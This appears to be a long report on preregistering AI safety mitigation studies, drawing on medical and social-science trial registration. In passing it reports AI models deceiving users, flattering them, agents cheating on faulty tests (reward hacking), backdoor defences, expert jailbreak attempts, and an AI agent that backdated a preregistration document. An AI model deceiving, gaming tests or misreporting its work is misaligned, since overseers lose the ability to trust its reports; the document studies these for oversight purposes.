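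Developers can add simulated users who respond to the model. OpenAI used them to test GPT-5.5 on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and graded every reply in the conversation instead of only the last. These users were deliberately adversarial, so the results don't estimate rates in ordinary use.

### Withholding a mitigation at random

The most direct way to measure an effect in deployment is to give the mitigation to most users and withhold it from a random few. Randomizing by user instead of by message lets the comparison include later turns and later conversations. Changes in traffic over time are also less likely to distort the comparison, because both groups use the product during the same weeks.

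Suppose again that the mitigation halves a rate of 10 harmful replies in 100,000, counting one reply per conversation. If the developer withholds the mitigation from 5% of users, it needs about 320,000 conversations in that group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Those users would receive about 32 harmful replies, 16 more than with the mitigation. Sixteen extra cases of flattery may be acceptable in order to learn whether the mitigation works, but 16 extra replies that encourage suicide would not be if the developer has good reason to expect the mitigation to prevent them.

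Several alternatives expose users to less risk. If an update can't reach everyone at once, the developer can choose at random who gets it first. It can compare two versions of a safeguard when it doesn't know which is better. If a filter blocks finished replies, the developer can grade them without showing them to users, although this doesn't reveal what users did next.

A randomised trial can still measure the wrong outcome. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes OpenAI's account of a GPT-4o update that made the model too flattering. Offline tests had generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users seemed to show that they liked the model, but some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. People may well like being flattered, so their approval was a poor measure of this problem.

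### Mitigations with both test and live figures

Very few reports give a mitigation's effect both on tests and in live traffic. In OpenAI's October 2025 update on sensitive conversations, described earlier, the relative effect was smaller in live traffic than on tests for both severe mental health symptoms and emotional reliance. For severe symptoms, 11% of the bad answers remained on the test, compared with about 35% in live traffic.

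For self-harm, the comparison depends on the test. The 65% cut in live traffic was close to the result on the main test, but larger than the 44% and 47% cuts in unsafe answers that OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports for the same update on two other self-harm tests. The live figures compare periods before and after the update, so the drop may partly have other causes.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives figures for three more comparisons. The sycophancy figures come from an early trial that compared two models on live traffic, while the others come from running models on prompts or conversations representative of real use.

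| Problem and models compared | Relative cut on tests | Relative cut in real or representative use | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 64% | 69% (free users), 75% (paid users) | Held or grew |
| Deception, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 64%, 82% and 90% on three tests | 56% | Shrank |
| Factual errors, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Over 80% | 65% | Shrank |

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 against sycophancy using conversations representative of real use, and the test messages also resembled real traffic, which may be why the effect held up. But the test scored the level of sycophancy, while the live trial measured how often it occurred, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

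The deception tests were much less like ordinary use. They involved broken tools, missing images and impossible coding tasks, and the model's training had included similar situations. In representative conversations, the monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's, a difference of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 30 to 78 points on the tests. False alarms may partly explain why the relative reduction was also smaller. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of all replies from each model, the true relative reduction would be 71% instead of the measured 56%.

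The relative effect shrank for four of the six problems and held or grew for the other two. Where it shrank, about 60% to 90% of the measured effect remained. This loss is much smaller than the sixfold drop in the effect of nudges, measured in percentage points, but it is weak evidence about mitigations in general. All six comparisons come from one company, which chose what to publish. Each compares whole models or updates rather than a single safeguard, and none involves attackers who adapt.

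Other reports leave out deployment results. In May 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT notes about safety concerns from earlier conversations. It reported that safe responses in tests spanning several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others, but it did not report how either rate changed in real use.

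## What trial registration changed in medicine and social science

Medical researchers have been trying for more than two decades to stop colleagues and companies from reporting only their best results. The remedies are four separate practices, often all called "registration", and each addresses a different fault.

| Practice | What it requires | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Listing every study before it begins | Studies that disappear without trace |
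| Analysis plan | Fixing the outcomes, exclusions and tests before seeing the data | Choosing whichever analysis looks best |
| Registered report | A journal reviews the plan and accepts the paper before anyone knows the results | Authors and journals dropping null results |
| Compulsory reporting | Posting the results by a deadline, whatever they are | Finished studies whose results stay private |

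Suppose a company runs ten trials of a useless drug and measures five unrelated outcomes in each. On average, about one of the ten will show a significant benefit on at least one outcome by chance. If the company publishes only that trial, the drug will seem to work. A registry would show that nine other trials exist, and an analysis plan would show which outcome the company had planned to judge the drug by. If all ten had been registered reports, a journal would have agreed to publish them before the results were known. Compulsory reporting would make the nine null results public even if no journal published them.

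### Large heart trials before and after 2000

The best-known evidence for registration comes from heart medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public registry, before their results appeared, and none of the earlier ones were.

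Registration could have caused the drop by stopping researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the results. In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If they had been free to present that benefit as the main result, about half of the later trials would have looked positive, not far below the earlier share.

But the dates don't fit this explanation very well. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then. The researchers registered those trials before publishing, but they can't have used the registry to commit to an outcome before the trials began. The institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Closer supervision might have kept researchers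 to their original outcomes without a public registry.

Going by the main outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list, the earlier trials also more often measured an intermediate sign of disease, such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery (16 of 30, compared with 4 of the 25 later trials). Lowering someone's blood pressure is usually easier than preventing their death. But this difference doesn't explain the whole drop, because among trials that measured deaths or events such as heart attacks, the share finding a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

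Kaplan and Irvin found that the share of trials using a placebo had barely changed, so tougher comparison treatments are an unlikely cause of the decline. They couldn't rule out that better routine care had left less for new treatments to improve. Very large trials also often find no benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covered 120 such trials across medicine, and only 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the decline, and their data can't show that it did.

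### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files

A better way to detect selection is to compare two records of the same trials. Drug companies seeking approval in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the plans and results of their trials, including the failures. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared these files with journal articles for 74 trials of 12 drugs. An update with the same title (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) added 30 trials of four newer drugs.

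| | Older drugs (approved 1987–2002) | Newer drugs (approved 2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials the FDA judged positive | 38 | 15 |
| Of these, published | 37 | 15 |
| Trials the FDA judged negative or questionable | 36 | 15 |
| Of these, published as such | 3 | 7 |
| Published as if positive | 11 | 2 |
| Not published | 22 | 6 |
| Average effect in FDA files (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.24 |
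| Average effect in journals (standard deviations) | 0.41 | 0.29 |

A doctor reading the journals would have thought 94% of the older trials were positive, but the FDA had judged only 51% of them positive. The published effect was about a third too large. Different drugs, patients or researchers can't explain this gap, because the journals and the FDA were describing the same trials.

The FDA had the complete list of trials, yet the journals still gave a badly distorted picture of the evidence. A confidential list protects a regulator from being misled, but it doesn't help doctors who read only the published papers.

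Reporting then improved. According to the update, 11% of negative trials were reported accurately for the older drugs (4 of 37, slightly different from the 2008 count) and 47% for the newer ones. The inflation of the average effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and disappeared when the analysis included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. In the years between, journals had begun to require registration and Congress had made registration and results reporting compulsory for many trials. But companies had also faced lawsuits and bad publicity over hidden antidepressant results. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major role, but accept that reporting might have improved a lot without them.

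Their list of the newer trials allows a more direct comparison between registered and unregistered trials. Eight of the 15 negative trials had an entry in a public registry, and companies reported six of those accurately. Of the seven with no entry, companies reported one accurately and left six unpublished. This is consistent with registration making trials harder to hide. However, five of the six unpublished trials tested one drug, vilazodone, so one company's decisions could account for most of the difference.

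### Registered reports in psychology

Registered reports show the largest difference. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

Registered reports and ordinary papers may have tested different kinds of hypothesis. Researchers choose whether to write a registered report, and the format especially appeals to those rechecking a doubtful finding, since a null result will still be published. This difference would produce more null results in registered reports even if ordinary papers were not selected for positive results.

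Selection must affect ordinary papers unless their studies were extraordinarily sensitive. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with 80% power would support only 80% of them. If the ordinary papers had that much power, at least 16 points of the 52-point gap come from selection in those papers. The other 36 could come from selection, from different hypotheses or from both. To find out, a journal could accept a set of study plans and then randomly choose which papers to judge again once the results were in.

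### Registration with and without an analysis plan

In economics, *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2022) covers 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading journals. It counts a trial as preregistered if its researchers registered it before it ended.

Registration alone made no clear difference. Among results close to the threshold for significance, those from preregistered trials were only about 2 percentage points less likely to be significant, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the selection model described earlier, a significant result was 1.65 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one if the trial was preregistered, and 1.67 times as likely if it wasn't.

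Among preregistered trials, those with a full analysis plan showed less bias toward significant results. Their results near the significance threshold were about 10 percentage points less likely to be significant, and the estimated preference for publishing significant results was 1.38, compared with 2.09 for trials without a plan. In the 2024 journal version, the researchers conclude that registrations often contain too little detail to restrict how people analyze the data.

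This is still a comparison between different researchers. Brodeur and colleagues adjusted for the journal and several author characteristics, but careful teams may both write detailed plans and avoid p-hacking. This is more plausible because results also showed fewer signs of p-hacking when researchers discussed statistical power in the registration, which doesn't stop anyone from trying another analysis. Researchers who discuss power may simply take more care or run larger trials.

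There was also relatively little p-hacking to prevent, because randomised trials in economics have less of it than other empirical methods. Registration might make more difference in fields where p-hacking is more common. The evidence from medicine is mixed. Brodeur and colleagues cite an unpublished study by Fang and Humphreys, who found no change in p-values near the significance threshold after medical journals began to require registration. *Preregistration templates as a new addition to the evidence-based toxicology toolbox* (Mellor, Corker and Whaley) cites a later study by Decker and Ottaviani that links preregistration to less p-hacking.

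### How registration fails in practice

Researchers often register trials late. By January 2020, they had entered more than 2,165 trials in the American Economic Association's registry but had preregistered only 1,153 of them. The association's journals have required registration for field experiments submitted since January 2018. Only 35% of the test results that Brodeur and colleagues took from those journals came from preregistered trials, though some of the papers were probably submitted before the rule. Only 29 of the 314 articles in their sample met a stricter definition, which required registration before the trial began.

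Ofosu and Posner reviewed 195 analysis plans in economics and political science and judged them not comprehensive enough to stop researchers from selecting favorable results. A plan to measure "wellbeing", for example, lets a researcher try a dozen scales and report the one with the best result.

**Switched outcomes and analyses.** *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* followed 105 antidepressant trials and found ten that were negative according to the FDA but positive in print, because their authors had left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for another. Turner and colleagues describe a subtler case involving two negative trials of desvenlafaxine, both registered. The trials' authors published them only as a combined analysis, and handled patients who dropped out with a different method from the one planned. The combined result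 was significant, but would not have been with the planned method (p = 0.27).

Franco and colleagues checked published papers from a programme of survey experiments against the original questionnaires. About 40% of the studies left out at least one experimental condition, and about 70% left out at least one outcome. Readers could find these omissions only by looking up the questionnaires.

Rules on registering trials and reporting their results are weakly enforced. Under a US law passed in 2007, companies and universities can be fined for failing to post trial results. By early 2022, more than $5 billion in fines had built up, and the government had not collected them. Journals have more immediate leverage. After leading medical editors announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials registered in advance, registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. But Turner and colleagues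 report that many journals with this policy still publish trials that researchers registered late or not at all.

Mellor and colleagues acknowledge that researchers rarely carry out or report preregistration perfectly, even in clinical research with clear rules. Two of them work for the Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration. Because of these lapses, a registry entry is useful mainly to someone who compares it with the published paper.

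### How the Office of Evaluation Sciences publishes its work

The Office of Evaluation Sciences, one of the two government units behind the nudge comparison, combines several of these practices. Its *OES Evaluation Policy* requires staff to commit to an analysis plan before they work with the data and to post it on the unit's website. Under its *Analysis Plan* template, they must finalise and date the plan before they receive any outcome data. *Analysis Plan Registration* (2021), a page for a trial then under way with the US Treasury, gives the date staff locked the plan and a link for checking when they uploaded it.

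After the first analysis, a second analyst who doesn't know the results writes new code and repeats the work from the raw data and the plan. The two analysts resolve any discrepancies before the Office of Evaluation Sciences releases the findings. This step catches coding errors and unplanned choices, which a registry entry alone would not reveal.

The unit keeps a public record of every evaluation it has launched and publishes the findings of every one it completes. It also decides whether to release the findings, so a partner agency can't withhold disappointing results. *Unexpected and Null Results Can Help Build Federal Evaluation* reports that a third of the unit's completed evaluations had null results. In the ordinary psychology papers, only 4% of first hypotheses were unsupported.

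In 2020, DellaVigna and Linos described the unit's practice of posting a plan for every project as recent. Many of the trials in their comparison therefore had no public plan. By 2025 the unit had completed over 100 impact evaluations, and in June 2026 it was recruiting evaluators for more.

The unit has some advantages that most researchers lack. Its outcomes usually come from records that agencies already keep, and its staff can finish a project without persuading a journal to publish it. But no outside body appears to enforce the unit's policy, so the policy depends on the unit continuing to follow it.

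### Which practices have the best support

The strongest evidence supports having a complete list of studies with the result of each one. The antidepressant comparison shows directly how much readers can be misled without such a list, because it covers the same trials as reported in the FDA's files and in the journals. A list without results is much less useful, since readers can tell that studies are missing but not what they found.

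Detailed analysis plans come next. They restrict the choices that allow p-hacking, and the economics data fit that explanation, but the same pattern could appear if more careful researchers were more likely to write such plans. The rationale for registered reports is even clearer, because a journal can't reject a paper for a null result that nobody has seen yet, but it is uncertain how much of the 52-point gap they explain. A brief registration with no plan and no duty to report has the weakest support. Registration wasn't randomly assigned in any of these comparisons, so all the estimates of its effect could partly reflect who chose to register or what else changed at the same time.

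Registration exposes selective reporting, but it does not make a result carry over to a new setting. An effect that depends on the particular people, messages or outcomes in a trial will still shrink elsewhere, however well the researchers registered the trial.

In August 2023, the Office of Evaluation Sciences and its partners ran a trial on 988, the US suicide and crisis line. They randomly assigned callers, by phone number, to hear either the existing recorded messages or a new version with a shorter introduction. Each group made about 197,000 calls over four weeks. Counsellors answered about 1,400 more calls with the new version, and the office estimated that using it for every call would let them answer 36,000 more calls a year.

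That forecast assumes that four weeks in August represent the rest of the year. It also counts calls rather than people. The share of callers who reached a counsellor by phone or text within 24 hours of their first call also rose, but the increase was not statistically significant, so some of the extra answered calls may have come from people who would otherwise have got through on a later attempt. The unit published both results, so readers can see the uncertainty, but they would need another trial, or a longer one, to resolve it.

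## Registering a study of a safety mitigation

*Safety Under Scaffolding*, itself a preregistered study, calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, though several other teams registered studies in 2026.

Vaccaro's registration template for experiments on AI agents covers the choices about models, prompts and grading described earlier. A mitigation study also needs entries for attackers, drawbacks for ordinary users and the effect expected in deployment.

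### What to record, in order

| Step | Cause of shrinkage it addresses | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| List the study when it starts | Studies that disappear after a poor result | Choices made within the study |
| Record the pilot history | A hidden search for the best version | Luck in the winning pilot score |
| Fix the claim, model version, comparison and prompts | Reporting only the combinations that worked | Prompts unlike real use |
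| Fix the grader, main outcome and exclusions | Changing how to count after seeing the scores | A grader that is consistently wrong |
| Fix the costs to harmless use | Leaving out drawbacks | Costs that nobody thought of |
| Fix the sample size | Low power, and stopping at a lucky moment | Differences between training runs, if the team trains only one model |
| State the attackers' budget | Weak or outdated attacks | Attackers with more skill or money |
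| Keep a fresh test set | Tuning to the test, and the winner's curse | Context shift |
| Forecast the deployment effect | Treating the test result as the forecast | The poor transfer itself |
| Report the result and every deviation | Unpublished null results and switched outcomes | A true result that holds only in the test |

None of these steps stops a model from behaving better when it recognises a test. If the mitigation changes the model, researchers should also register how they will measure test awareness with and without the mitigation.

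The pilot history includes how many versions the team tried, on which models, and whether early results shaped the claim. For example, *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) disclosed in its registration that the team had run two small trials and knew the results before writing the plan. It left all 99 results for the models in those trials out of its headline figures.

Under Vaccaro's template, researchers give the exact model version, the dates they used it and the full text of every prompt. The dates matter because a company can change a model without renaming it. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails, found that results from models hosted by companies drifted by up to 10 percentage points between collection dates. A team that tests its filter in May against a baseline from March could mistake that drift for an effect of the filter, so the plan should require the team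 to run the baseline and the filter test in the same period.

The plan also needs a rule for answers that the grader refuses to grade. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the grader refused 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly ones where the attack had succeeded. Counting them as failed attacks would have understated the attack success rate by 7 to 9 points for each defence. For the mitigation's side effects, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends naming possible harms in advance and reporting all of them, including those that aren't statistically significant.

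A plan can allow for surprises by stating how the team will respond to them. For example, the team might write, "If fewer than 20% of the prompts produce a harmful answer without the filter, we will switch to the reserve set." Vaccaro's template allows such rules as long as researchers write them before seeing the data.

Careful planning doesn't guarantee that a test measures what it is meant to. *Safety Under Scaffolding* planned to test for sycophancy with questions that turned out not to measure it. The paper added a suitable benchmark in a dated addendum and kept the old questions as a control.

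### The form filled in for the invented filter

Suppose the filter that cut harmful answers from 40% to 4% was the best of 15 versions in a pilot. The team now wants a reliable estimate of its effect.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Start | 2 March, study number 41 |
| Pilot history | 15 versions, each tried on its own 200 hard prompts; version 9 did best (40% to 4%) |
| Claim | Version 9 blocks more than 75% of harmful answers to hard prompts |
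| Comparison | The same safety-trained model without the filter |
| Test set | 1,000 new hard prompts that nobody on the team has seen |
| Grader | One named model with fixed instructions; two people label every answer it refuses to grade, plus 200 others |
| Main outcome | Share of harmful answers that the filter blocks |
| Cost to harmless use | Harmless replies blocked, out of 50,000 replies from recent traffic; people read every blocked reply |
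| Exclusions | Technical failures only, after one retry |
| Attackers' budget | Ten paid experts with 40 hours each and up to 100 attempts at each of 100 forbidden requests; the same again without the filter |
| Deployment forecast | The filter blocks 65% of harmful answers in live traffic (80% interval: 45% to 80%) |
| Publication | Within 12 months, whatever the results |

The claim is a 75% cut, although the pilot suggested 90%, because the best version's pilot score was probably partly luck. If all 15 versions were equally good, a lowest score of 4% would suggest a true rate of about 7%, a cut of about 82%.

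The forecast is lower still because live traffic contains more long conversations, where the team expects the filter to block only 40% of harmful answers, compared with 88% for blunt requests. As in the earlier example, blunt requests account for 90% of harmful answers in the test and half in live traffic, so the team expects the filter to cut harmful answers by 83% in the test and 64% in use. If 10 in 10,000 answers were harmful without the filter, about 3.5 would remain with it.

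The team also registers what would count as failure:

- **Main claim:** the filter blocks fewer than 317 of the roughly 400 harmful answers in the test. The 95% interval would then include 75%.
- **Cost:** the filter blocks more than 15 of the harmless replies, so that the true rate could be above 0.05%.
- **Attackers:** the filter lowers their success rate after 100 attempts by less than 20 percentage points.
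- **Forecast:** the share blocked in live traffic falls outside 45% to 80%.

The filter has about a 95% chance of passing the main test if it truly blocks 82% of harmful answers, and about a 3% chance if it truly blocks only 75%. To check the forecast after release, the team would grade 200,000 random replies, including those the filter blocked. About 200 would be harmful, which is enough to estimate the share of harmful replies blocked to within about 7 percentage points.

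Suppose the filter blocks 332 harmful answers (83%) and 9 harmless ones, and later blocks 58% of harmful answers in live traffic. The experts succeed on 97 of the 100 requests without the filter and on 88 with it. The filter has passed three of its tests and failed the one on attackers. The team can recommend the filter against everyday misuse, but the team has to report that determined attackers got past it. Without a registration, the team could have published the 90% from the pilot and left out the experts' results.

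The form should also cover predictions that turn out to be untestable. *TARE* (2026), a study of the drawbacks of defending models against backdoors (hidden triggers planted in training), gave each registered prediction a probability and counted untestable ones as failures. One prediction, given a 65% probability, needed results at five levels of poisoning, but two of those levels failed a registered quality check. *TARE* counted the prediction as a failure even though the data pointed in the predicted direction.

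### Plans filed after quiet piloting

A team could run the whole study in private, keep the version that worked and then register the result it already has as a prediction. AI experiments make this easy because they are cheap to repeat. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who doubt that preregistration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap repetition makes registration more necessary, because teams are more likely to try many versions without disclosing them. That seems right, but registration doesn't stop a team from misstating when it ran the study.

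*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) discloses that an AI agent registered one of the paper's analyses a day after computing the result, in a document that said the registration came first. The agent designed, ran and wrote up the research under a human author's direction. The project has since withdrawn the document, and the paper describes the analysis as unregistered.

Vaccaro's template includes a signed statement that data collection has not begun. People can lie in such a statement, though lying is riskier if they must also share their raw outputs. A stronger safeguard is to give a fresh test set to someone outside the team, who runs it only after the plan is public. The team can then pilot on other prompts as much as it likes, as long as it reports the result from the fresh test set, whatever that result is.

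### Models that change every few weeks

A plan that names a model version may be out of date before the study ends. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) makes use of the frequent release of new models. Researchers develop their method on current models, register it and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. They can't tune the method on that model because it doesn't exist yet when they register. The plan needs precise rules for which models are eligible and when to skip one, for example if too many of its answers are unusable.

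Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks where the true effect was zero. In one, models judged which of two days' food logs had fewer calories. In the other, models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020. Across 20 models and 11 ways of running the tasks, a false effect on one model did not appear on the next model in 32 of 44 cases for the food logs and 17 of 23 for the reviews. In the preregistered part of the study, it did not appear in 6 of 7 cases. Someone registering a study on a random day would have waited a median of 10 days for the next model.

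Much of this benefit may come from repeating the test rather than from using a new model. In the food task, a result counted as a false effect if at least 53 of 100 answers went the wrong way. An unbiased method would reach that threshold by luck about 31% of the time, so a repeat on 100 fresh items would remove about 69% of lucky results even with the same model. That is close to the 73% that Thomas and colleagues found. A new model is still a better test if the method exploits a quirk of the old one.

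The approach suits filters and instructions, which a developer can move from one model to the next. For safety training, researchers would have to register the training method and apply it to a new model, which costs much more. If a model becomes unavailable, a dated amendment is enough. The plan for one study in *Alignment Backfire* had two such amendments.

### How researchers register studies now

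The largest recent example is *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 preregistered experiments on cheating, with 20,111 AI agents from six commercial models. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. Before each experiment, Vaid saved a plan that fixed the design, sample size, main outcome, comparisons and analysis code, and gave a prediction interval for each hypothesis. Most experiments had 84 agents in each condition, a number Vaid chose by simulating the study with rates from earlier ones.

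Vaid dated every amendment, gave the reason for it and excluded pilot runs. The paper also discloses that, after the first experiment, Vaid revised the program that flagged cheating. Only 78% of its flags were correct in that experiment, compared with at least 99% in the next six. Vaid decided to pool the experiments only after running them, so treats the separate registered tests as confirmatory.

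These are good habits, but outsiders can't check them yet because Vaid kept the plans in the project's own repository and will release them when the article is published. A public registry would have given each plan an independently recorded date from the start.

The experiments also show how a well-registered effect can fail to carry over to other conditions. One mitigation was a warning in the team's chat that the test was faulty and that the rules forbade cheating. When agents had seen a teammate's unlabelled cheat, the warning reduced the number who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. But when the cheat was labelled "accepted", 82% of agents still cheated after the warning. Placing a note from an honest agent in the shared record instead of the chat barely helped, with 78 of 84 agents cheating compared with 81 without it. A developer who knew only the result for unlabelled cheats would greatly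 overestimate the warning's effect in a system that labels work as accepted.

*Fool's Gold* (2026) shows how registration helps readers judge a result. The study tested a defence for models that anyone can download. If someone strips out a model's safety training, the defence is meant to put a fatal flaw in the harmful instructions the model gives. The researchers had registered a minimum of 40% flawed answers. One of the eight defended models reached only 20%, which the paper reported as a failure.

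Every registered study should include a table of what the researchers planned, what they did and how the two differed. *IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether models withhold medical information, includes one. The study's plan called for a detailed evaluation of every answer in the main phase and excluded pilot data. The researchers evaluated only 245 of the 3,600 answers, added 540 scores from a pilot and skipped a planned check of these evaluations against physicians. Because the table lists these changes, readers can put less weight on the results that depend on those scores.

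### Cost, low uptake and who could require registration

In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher proposed a public registry linked to a journal that would accept null results, but concluded it probably wasn't a good idea. Writing up failures takes time, and researchers gain little from publishing them somewhere their colleagues don't respect. A failed project is also weak evidence if the team was incompetent, so experts would have to spend time reviewing entries. Scher suggested more modest steps, such as small grants for writing up negative results.

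A serious worry is that few researchers would register their studies. An earlier volunteer effort, the *Anti Publication Bias Registry*, let people in the effective altruism community list their experiments on a wiki. Commenters on its launch liked the idea but doubted that many people would use it, and one noted that stating the questions properly in advance takes real work.

Some of the burden is avoidable. A team has to choose its model, prompts and grader anyway, so writing them down takes little extra time. The most demanding items in the invented filter's form are the fresh prompts and the 800 hours of expert attacks, which a serious test needs with or without registration. Including a defence known to work would help address Scher's point about competence. If the study detects that defence's effect but finds none for the new filter, incompetence is a less likely explanation.

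Navaie proposes a code of eight duties, and how many apply depends on the claim. Exploratory work needs little more than clear labels and a list of uncertainties. A research claim needs a preregistration or analysis plan and a full report that includes null results. A claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk also needs an independent replication or an outside attempt to break the method, and a claim used to justify deployment needs all eight duties. A pilot of the invented filter would fall in the lowest tier, and the number in a release report would fall in the highest.

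Navaie scored eight influential alignment papers against the code, and none earned any points for full reporting. The sample wasn't random, and a second person checked only three papers. Navaie accepts that a company acting alone would bear costs that its competitors avoid, so the code relies on journals, funders and regulators to require the work. For example, Navaie suggests that funders spend 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims.

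So far, few venues that publish AI safety research require preregistration. Riedel, a co-founder of the new Alignment Journal, thinks that fighting selective reporting would require making it compulsory, but sees this as a collective-action problem between journals. The journal planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. Some neighbouring fields offer a model. ICSME's *Call for Registrations* invites software researchers to submit their methods for review before they run the study. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* gives attempts to reproduce published results an official track at a major AI conference, which helps to catch errors but doesn't reveal unpublished studies. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, includes a question about whether a test's developers publicly registered its design before building it.

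According to Navaie, an organisation can comply with the main US risk framework for AI and the international management standard without preregistering an analysis plan. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should make developers publish and defend the assumptions behind their safety tests, with review by outside experts. This would complement registration. In the example, the forecast of 65% depends on the assumption that half of the harmful answers in live traffic come from long conversations, and the developer would have to defend that assumption.

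### A complete registry inside a developer

The nudge comparison was possible because two government units had kept a record of every trial. An AI developer could keep a similar record of its mitigation studies. The developer would have a stronger motive than those units to leave out failures, so the record's design has to make omissions hard.

Software should create the entry when someone starts a test, because people forget and may later decide that a failed study was "only a pilot". There are also too many tests to fill in every form by hand. Anthropic's automated search for training methods, described earlier, produced about 1,600 transcripts. Each ordinary run could get one automatic line with its date, model, mitigation and score. Teams would need to file the full form only for studies that support a release decision or a public claim. The server holding the fresh test set would not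 run a test until the team had filed that form, and it would log every use.

The same software can compare plans with reports. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes a ledger that links each registered rule to its experimental result. The reported results include two that the researchers would have preferred not to get. A developer could use such a ledger to flag any registered outcome missing from the final report.

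Safety staff need access to the whole registry, including the failures, so that they don't repeat them. An outside auditor and a government institute should have access too. The public could immediately see the number of studies, with a title and date for each unless these would reveal something dangerous.

A sensible deadline for publishing results is the model's release or 12 months after the study began, whichever is earlier. The deadline should also apply to abandoned studies, because otherwise a developer could hide a poor result by never finishing the study. Results from an abandoned study should come with a sentence on why the team stopped.

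**How an outsider can check for missing studies.** Numbering registry entries sequentially exposes deletions, but not studies that nobody registered. To find unregistered studies, an auditor needs a second record kept for another purpose, such as the log of computing jobs or the bills from outside testers. If the auditor draws 300 test runs at random from the job log and finds them all in the registry, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the logged test runs are missing from it.

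Checking a sample of runs is a poor way to find a few hidden studies. If the developer had left out 5 runs in 5,000, a sample of 300 would miss all five about 73% of the time. Comparing the two lists in full by computer is better. Even a full comparison would miss a study that a contractor ran on its own machines, so the auditor should also check payments to contractors and let staff report missing entries in confidence. Public safety reports should also include the study number for every effect they report.

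The entries can be complete and still be inaccurate. Navaie suggests choosing some important claims by lottery for independent testing, so that a developer can't steer the checks towards its best work. Bowen and colleagues recommend giving government institutes access to models without their mitigations, which would let an institute repeat a comparison of a model with and without the mitigations.

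After a few years, the developer could use the registry to make a comparison that AI safety now lacks, between the average effect in its public reports, the average effect of all the mitigations it had tested, and the effects in live traffic.

### Sealed, delayed and regulator-only entries

Some plans contain details that would help an attacker or a competitor. The developer can restrict these entries in three ways.

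| Type of entry | What the public sees at first | What it sees later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | A code that fixes the plan's contents | The plan, if the developer opens it | The developer can seal rival plans and open only one |
| Delayed | A title and an opening date | Everything, on that date | Some details may still be dangerous |
| Regulator-only | At most the number of studies | Nothing more | Published results can remain selective |

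A sealed entry relies on a hash, a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can work out the file's contents from the hash. Publishing the hash on a dated public page proves that the plan existed by that date, but a team could seal ten plans with different predictions and reveal only the plan whose prediction came true. Sealed entries should therefore be numbered, and the team should have to open all of them.

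*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) studied the software around a language model. The researchers filed their plan with a public archive in November 2026, under an embargo until July 2027, and recorded the plan's hash. They ended the embargo early, when they posted the paper.

Registering a study only with a regulator protects secrets best, but doctors were misled about antidepressants even though the regulator had every trial on file. The solution is to publish the outcome without the method. For example, a developer could report that attackers got past a filter against biological misuse more often than the registered limit allowed, while showing the prompts and the successful attacks only to the regulator.

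Trade secrets rarely justify hiding a whole study. Navaie points out that drug companies publish their trial plans and safety data but not how they make the drug. A developer could likewise publish its claim about the filter, the thresholds and the results, and keep the filter's design and training data private. Delaying release is enough to protect most commercial details, since they lose value as newer models replace the old one.

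Registration is harder when a study involves dangerous details. Scher worries that gaps in a registry could point novices towards hazardous research, and that a researcher who has registered a study might feel bound to publish a dangerous result. Describing studies in broad categories and releasing entries in batches would make the gaps less informative. The registered plan can also state that the team may withhold dangerous findings after an independent review.

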